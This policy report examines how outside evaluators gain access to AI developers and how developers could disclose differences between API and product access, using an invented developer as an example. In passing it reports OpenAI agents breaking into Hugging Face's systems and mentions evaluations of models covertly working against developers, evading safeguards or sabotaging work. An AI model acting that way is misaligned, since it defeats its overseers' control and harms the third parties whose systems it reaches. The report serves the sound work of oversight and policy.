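METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have established this from published material, so this finding is probably the best argument for giving evaluators access to internal records.

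### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic set up a separate and more permanent arrangement in October 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes its three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR's six embedded staff as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

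OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table combines details from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News.

| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no end date announced | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact narrow categories |
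| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Length not announced | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | By agreement with OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
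| Goodfire at OpenAI | Length not announced | Models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Reinforcement learning, the subject of METR's work at OpenAI, is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers or actions.

OpenAI's arrangements are useful but fall short of employee-level access. The assessors have limited time and limited contact with staff, and thezvi points out that they can't read the company's internal Slack messages. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, described outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access, even though Altman had promised much more.

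Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each research team member and chooses which employees the team may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these objections are based on the published terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

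The two companies do differ, though Anthropic's arrangement hasn't yet had a hard test. McCandlish said that METR's 11-week assessment was separate from it, so the heavy redactions happened under the older terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the new terms allow limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Most of what METR described losing in November, such as evidence on the causes of faster progress, doesn't obviously fall into any of these areas. The next report on a similar subject will show how narrowly Anthropic interprets them.

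### The terms that decide what an evaluation is worth

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the models, computing power, data and money it depends on. In the 12 African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators who controlled only the design were at most partly independent. Most of these projects had far fewer resources than METR, but the distinction fits the OpenAI agreement well. METR sets its own priorities and can change its methods as it learns more, but only within one training run and the access the two sides agreed on.

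**Scope** can determine an evaluation's result before any testing begins. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three outside researchers investigated. Goyal and colleagues report that they had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. On those terms, they could explain much about the incident but couldn't test whether the model would do it again.

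**Staff interviews** are valuable because employees know things the documents omit. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and mistakes, and Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. Interviews also depend on employees being willing to talk. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, and worries that this will discourage others from talking.

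**Redactions** do less harm if the evaluator can describe them. Anthropic lets METR explain in general terms what Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removals. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator with both drafts can judge whether the missing parts would change a reader's mind.

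**Publication rights** can also influence the developer. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the original and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers could therefore see how the criticism had affected the company's argument. Publishing only the second version would have made Anthropic's first draft look better than it was.

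**Funding** creates pressure even when the developer gives no money. METR is funded by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access and tokens, which it also uses for its other research. A company that disliked a report could stop providing them. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which may be very useful but is not an independent audit.

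*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

**Staff numbers** limit how much evaluators can read. The three researchers at OpenAI were first given two days on site and ended up with six, or 18 person-days in total. Apollo's six people will have around 500 person-days over four months if they work full time. The smaller team had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, and team member Ryan Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

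Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right if "audit" means a general assurance that the company is safe. But six people with good access can answer a few specific questions well, and METR's reports have been most convincing where they answered such questions.

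*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels so that readers don't confuse a narrow check with a broad one. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors mostly assess particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to the second level, while OpenAI's four narrower projects are more like the first.

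The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when their assumptions stop being true. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments, for example, concerned the agents of February and March, and METR expected it to become outdated quickly. A company that quoted it in December as evidence about its current models would be misusing it.

### Leaks, misuse and trade secrets

Developers take a risk when they give outside evaluators access to their systems. A model that doesn't refuse would be valuable to criminals, and raw reasoning or training data would be valuable to competitors. An evaluator that works with several companies is also an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and, in a separate incident, systematically probed its public infrastructure. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive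 information, but a future attack could.

Most of this risk depends on where the material is kept. Evaluators can test a dangerous model on the developer's own machines, with their requests logged, without ever holding a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that some documents could go to only part of the audit team, to read on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for that and pass on a summary. Given Greenblatt's experience, this last option needs care, and the auditor should be able to check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

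These precautions make access slower and more expensive without compromising an evaluator's independence. A developer does compromise that independence when it controls the evaluator's questions, interviews or conclusions. Security can justify vetting the people who will see confidential material, as long as the developer can't reject someone for criticising it. It is harder to see why security would require OpenAI to choose which employees Apollo may speak to, since Apollo already needs OpenAI's agreement to publish what they say.

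Trade secrets are the hardest case because the evidence the public would need can itself be the secret, as it was in METR's November assessment. thezvi suggests that Congress obtain the full report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that company boards, executives and sometimes regulators get unredacted audits while the public gets a shorter version. A second evaluator could also read the full text under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR's report was about 100 pages long, so this review would take a small team days or weeks. Anthropic's competitors would learn nothing new from the answer.

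## Disclosing differences in access

Evaluators can sometimes read a developer's confidential records, but a company deciding whether to build on a model has only what the developer publishes. It usually has to piece together differences in access from changelogs, pricing footnotes and system cards. The developer already knows what each of its channels offers, so it could publish how they differ in one place with little effort.

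### A register entry

A disclosure register is a public, dated list of access differences. Each entry should state which channel has which access, why, when the difference began and when it will end, who may apply, which version underwent safety testing, and who checked the entry. It should also indicate roughly how much the difference matters.

The entry below is for an invented developer, Northmere. Northmere sells a model called Tern 4 and a coding product called Tern Studio, whose "long-run mode" lets the model work on one task for up to 12 hours.

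| Question | Northmere's entry |
|---|---|
| Which channel has what? | Tern Studio: Tern 4, snapshot of 2 November, up to 12 hours per task. Public API and cloud resellers: the same snapshot, up to 2 hours. Staff: same as Tern Studio. |
| Since when? | Staff since 1 September 2026, all Studio subscribers since 10 November. |
| How much does it matter? | On Northmere's 400-task test, Tern 4 completed 61% of tasks with long-run mode and 48% without. The launch post quotes 61%. |
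| Why? | Capacity: long runs tie up chips that are fully booked until January. Safety: the monitor that stops runaway tasks works only with Studio's logs. |
| Until when? | The API will have the mode by 10 February 2027. If Northmere misses that date, it will publish the reason and a new date. |
| Who may apply for early access? | Any API customer, including makers of rival coding tools. There are 40 places, and Northmere answers within 10 working days. |
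| Which version did safety testers use? | Outside testers: the 20 October snapshot through the API, without long-run mode. Northmere's staff: the 2 November snapshot, with the mode. |
| Who checked this entry? | The Alder Institute, an outside evaluator, confirmed on 9 November that Studio and the API used the same weights. It did not check the capacity claim. |

The capacity and safety reasons are listed separately because they can stop applying at different times. If the chips arrive in January but the monitor still works only in Studio, customers will know that only the safety reason remains. The row on safety testing contains the least flattering fact, that no outsider tested the mode Northmere is selling.

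Northmere could instead have published this:

> Tern 4 is available in Tern Studio and through our API. Some advanced features may roll out gradually to ensure safety and reliability. External experts tested Tern 4 before release.

All three sentences are true, but a builder who reads them next to the launch post will expect the API to complete 61% of similar tasks, when the right figure is 48%. For a builder running 1,000 tasks a month, that means 130 fewer completed tasks than expected. The builder will also assume that the external experts tested what Studio users now have. Northmere makes no specific commitment by saying "gradually".

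Readers can judge an entry by asking what would prove it wrong. If an entry gives 10 February as the date the API will have long-run mode, anyone can check that day, but no event could contradict "may roll out gradually".

A register also needs a threshold, because developers run many small experiments and listing them all would make the important differences hard to find. Northmere might list any difference in models, tools, limits or prices that lasts more than a week. It should list safeguards that weaken answers however briefly they last, since Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5 lasted only about two days.

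### What existing law requires

No law in the EU, California or New York requires a register like this for model APIs. Several require parts of one.

| Rule | Does it cover a model API? | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Yes | In force | No comparison with the developer's own product |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed | Voluntary, in use | The same, and authorities get more than builders do |
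| California's SB 53 | Yes, for the most heavily trained models | In force | Concerns catastrophic risk only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, for the most heavily trained models | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| EU platform-to-business regulation, Article 7 | Usually not | In force, with repeal under negotiation | Written for marketplaces |

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build on it. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its release date and distribution methods, the tools needed to integrate it, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce it since August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) approved amendments to the Act in June that mainly delayed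 the rules for high-risk systems and do not appear to have changed this duty.

The Act requires a description only of what builders get, so Northmere could comply by telling them about the API's two-hour limit without mentioning that Studio allows 12. If a model is available only in the developer's own product, arguably nobody is entitled to the documentation, since no outsider can build on it.

The June amendments may help with supervision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, they clarify the powers of the AI Office, part of the Commission, over systems built on their developer's own model. Codex is such a system. With some exceptions, one authority can therefore examine both the product and its model, which puts it in a good position to ask how the product's access differs from a builder's.

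The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code's documentation form covers distribution channels and marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or builders. Builders can also ask for further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and signatories should normally answer within 14 days. A builder could use this to ask Northmere whether the two-hour limit applies to the model itself or only to the API, but only if it already suspects a difference.

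Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on them (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. However, a restriction that affects only API customers may not count as "generally applicable".

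The law also covers models that only staff use. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state could therefore learn of an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2, but the summaries are exempt from public records requests and need not describe what customers lack.

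An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for its disclosures. It also defined catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A month's delay in releasing a coding model would cause far less harm. The law does prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that falsely implied outsiders had tested a dangerous capability could face enforcement if someone found out. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

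*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and that it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties resemble California's. According to PRIA's *New York S 8828*, a summary from a legislation-tracking service, they include a published framework, with rules for internal use, and a transparency report for each new model. The Act also creates a rule-making office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office might be able to require a comparison of channels if the comparison bears on safety.

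A separate bill in the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to assess whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A difference in access would matter to that assessment only if the developer's framework mentioned it.

Federal policy could weaken both states' laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could block it.

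### The platform-to-business regulation

Article 7 of the European Union's 2019 platform-to-business regulation comes closest to requiring a register. It was written for services such as online marketplaces, whose owners often compete with the other businesses selling there. The owner's terms must describe any "differentiated treatment" of its own goods or services and the main economic, commercial or legal reasons for it. The description must cover charges, access to data, and access to any "technical interfaces" that are relevant to the other businesses and connected with using the service.

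Article 7 does not apply to model APIs, because the regulation covers only services that let businesses offer goods or services to consumers and that help start direct transactions between them. A company that builds a coding tool on Claude uses the API as a component and finds its customers elsewhere, and many of those customers are businesses, which the regulation does not count as consumers. If Article 7 did apply, OpenAI's terms in November 2025 would have had to mention the Codex endpoint and explain why API customers couldn't use it. An app directory inside a chatbot, where outside companies sell to the public, could be covered by the regulation.

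Even where it applies, Article 7 has weaknesses. It covers treatment that a company gives "or might give", which encourages companies to write catch-all sentences like Northmere's. Member states decide how to enforce it, and the regulation doesn't oblige them to impose fines.

The regulation also requires a covered service to give written reasons when it restricts a business's access, and 30 days' notice when it ends the whole service. This rule would have helped Windsurf, which complained of short notice when Anthropic cut its access to Claude.

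The regulation may be repealed. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records that the Commission proposed this in November 2025. The proposal would have kept a few articles until the end of 2032, but not Article 7. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) pointed out that the Digital Markets Act relies on the regulation for some of its definitions, so legislators would have to amend that Act first.

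The member states prefer to repeal only parts of the regulation. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) lists the articles to delete, and Article 7 is not among them. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) kept that approach and added a review of the remaining articles every three years. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, that position would still repeal only parts of the regulation, and talks must wait until Parliament adopts its own position. Article 7 therefore still seems to be in force, and it will probably survive if the Council's position is adopted. Extending it to model APIs would require a new definition of the services covered.

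### Parity promises and maximum delays

Disclosing a difference in access doesn't remove it. A developer could go further by promising API customers every model, tool and setting at the same time as its own products get them. OpenAI gave API customers this equal access with GPT-5.4 and the GPT-6.2 models, but never promised to continue. A promise in the API contract would protect customers much more than one in a blog post, because they could sue over it. The promise would also need to define "setting", or the developer could withhold a useful feature by calling it part of the harness.

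A maximum delay is easier to accept, since it leaves time for a staged launch. A 30-day limit would have changed none of OpenAI's delays for the Codex models that reached the API, while a 14-day limit would have shortened two. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI kept mostly to Codex, would have exceeded either limit. A developer could also avoid the limit by replacing each exclusive model with a new one before the time ran out. The delay should therefore be counted from the first release of a capability rather than of a named model.

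Scarce hardware is a fair reason for an exception, as with Spark. The developer could then offer outside builders a fixed share of the capacity.

### Equivalence of inputs

British telecoms regulation provides a stricter model. In the early 2000s, BT owned nearly all the copper lines into British homes, and its retail arm competed with companies that had to rent those lines. BT's staff could order and repair lines through internal systems that worked better than the ones its rivals had to use. BT gave the regulator, Ofcom, legally binding undertakings in 2005 to avoid an investigation that could have led to its break-up.

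The main one was equivalence of inputs. For the products it covered, BT had to supply its own retail arm and its rivals with the same product, at the same price, on the same timescale and through the same systems, and give both the same information about the product. The only differences allowed were trivial ones and those covered by a short list of exceptions, which included network security. BT moved the staff who ran the local network into a new division, Openreach, and built a shared ordering system. A board with a majority of independent members monitored compliance.

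The rule gave BT a reason to fix the systems its rivals used, because its own retail arm now suffered from the same faults. The number of lines on which rivals had installed their own equipment rose from well under half a million in late 2005 to more than five million by the end of 2008, though lower wholesale prices also contributed.

BT's accounts show about £150 million in one-off costs over the first three financial years. BT also had to move millions of existing customers to the new systems, which took years and required Ofcom to agree to later deadlines. The rule did not cover decisions about what to build, and in 2016 Ofcom concluded that BT could still favour its retail arm when planning network investment. The following year, BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company.

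For released models, a developer could copy part of this with fairly little effort. Codex can already run on the public API, so OpenAI could restrict it to documented endpoints for every customer and list any exceptions in a register. This might also improve quality, since staff who use the same version as customers notice the same faults.

The rest fits models badly:

- A phone line has a simple specification that changes slowly. A model's usefulness depends partly on the harness its developer had in mind during training, and equal access to an endpoint doesn't give a rival any say in that.
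- An equal price means little inside one company. If Claude Code paid Anthropic's full API price on paper, the money would move from one part of Anthropic to another, and the $200 plan could stay as it is.
- BT could not use a new input until the shared system could supply it to everyone. That is tolerable for a product that lasts 20 years, but less so for a model that lasts three months.
- BT had a near-monopoly over something its rivals could not replace. No model developer has been shown to have one.

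A looser version, equivalence of outputs, requires the supplier to give rivals comparable results but lets it use different systems to provide them. This suits models better, because a developer could keep a special endpoint for its own product if builders could get similar performance from the public one. But someone has to test whether the results are comparable, for example by running the same harness on both channels.

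### Disclosure through the courts

If a developer won't disclose a difference voluntarily, a builder with a legal claim can ask a court to order disclosure. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found that to get evidence this way, claimants have to show why they need it, which is often impossible without the evidence. The paper calls this the privatization of proof, since the company that holds the evidence can demand a justification and also withhold what the claimant needs to provide one.

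Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples in criminal cases. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where defendants asked for its source code. One of these courts, in California, reasoned that published descriptions of the method were enough. A New Jersey court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021), after hearing about a similar program called FST. Auditors had obtained FST's code only because another court ordered its release, and they found an undocumented design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

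A builder who suspects that an API serves a weaker model than the developer's product also needs more than published descriptions, because two channels can fit the same description and still differ. A statistical test that finds a difference, a dated page or a leaked line of code can provide the initial evidence that the court wants. The builder should also ask early for the developer to preserve the relevant snapshots and logs, because developers often update or retire models and the disputed version may no longer exist by the time a judge rules.

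Access alone may not be enough. Cen and colleagues list seven advantages that AI companies have over claimants: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers could search its training data. The *Times* said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when programs and results on one machine disappeared. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed how the machines had been used.

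The paper's most useful idea is that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a builder doesn't need a model's weights to prove that two channels differ. Signed hashes of the weights, routing records for the builder's own requests, or a supervised test on both channels could be enough, and none of these would help a competitor copy the model. Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges based on relevance, proportionality, necessity and who should bear the cost.

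Courts are a poor substitute for a register. A claim can take years, and companies have often settled after compelled disclosure exposed clear flaws. The evidence often stays under a confidentiality order, so later customers may learn nothing from the case.

### Objections to disclosure

People can get around a safeguard more easily if they know its details, such as a classifier's threshold or the phrases that trigger it, but knowing only that it exists and what subject it covers helps them much less. A register could state that Tern 4 limits help with a certain kind of research and that users will see a notice, without explaining how Northmere detects such requests. The platform-to-business regulation makes a similar distinction for search rankings, where companies must describe the main factors but need not reveal algorithms or information that would help people manipulate results.

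Confidential disclosure works well for the details of a safeguard, because a regulator or evaluator can test whether the classifier is accurate and no broader than the developer claims. But it doesn't replace telling users that the safeguard exists. If a regulator alone had known about the limit on Fable 5, customers would have been no better off.

Trade secrecy is a weak objection to disclosing that API customers lack a feature already on sale in a developer's product, because competitors can buy a subscription and study the feature. The objection is stronger for unreleased models, whose names, abilities and dates would reveal the developer's plans to competitors. Confidential disclosure to a regulator or evaluator answers most of this objection, because the main public interest in an internal model is whether it is dangerous, and they can examine that. The public register could still state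 that such models exist and who has examined them.

Developers should document what they redact. PRIA's *California SB 53* notes that developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish under that law, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted records for five years. A register could use the same rule.

The third objection is that parity could delay releases for everyone. If the API needs extra safeguards and both channels must open together, the developer's own customers have to wait. If OpenAI could not have offered GPT-5.2-Codex through the API any sooner, a strict parity rule would have made Codex users wait almost four weeks longer, and the only benefit to API customers would have been that their rivals had to wait too. If OpenAI could have opened the API sooner, the rule would have given the company a strong reason to do so.

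Confidential disclosure can't remove this drawback, which comes from the duty to release together, not from publishing information. But it can help decide when an exception is justified. The developer could show an evaluator which safeguard is unfinished and why its own product doesn't need it, and the evaluator could confirm a short extension without publicly describing the weakness. This process would take longer than GPT-5.5's one-day delay, so a rule should allow a week or two before a developer has to ask for an extension.
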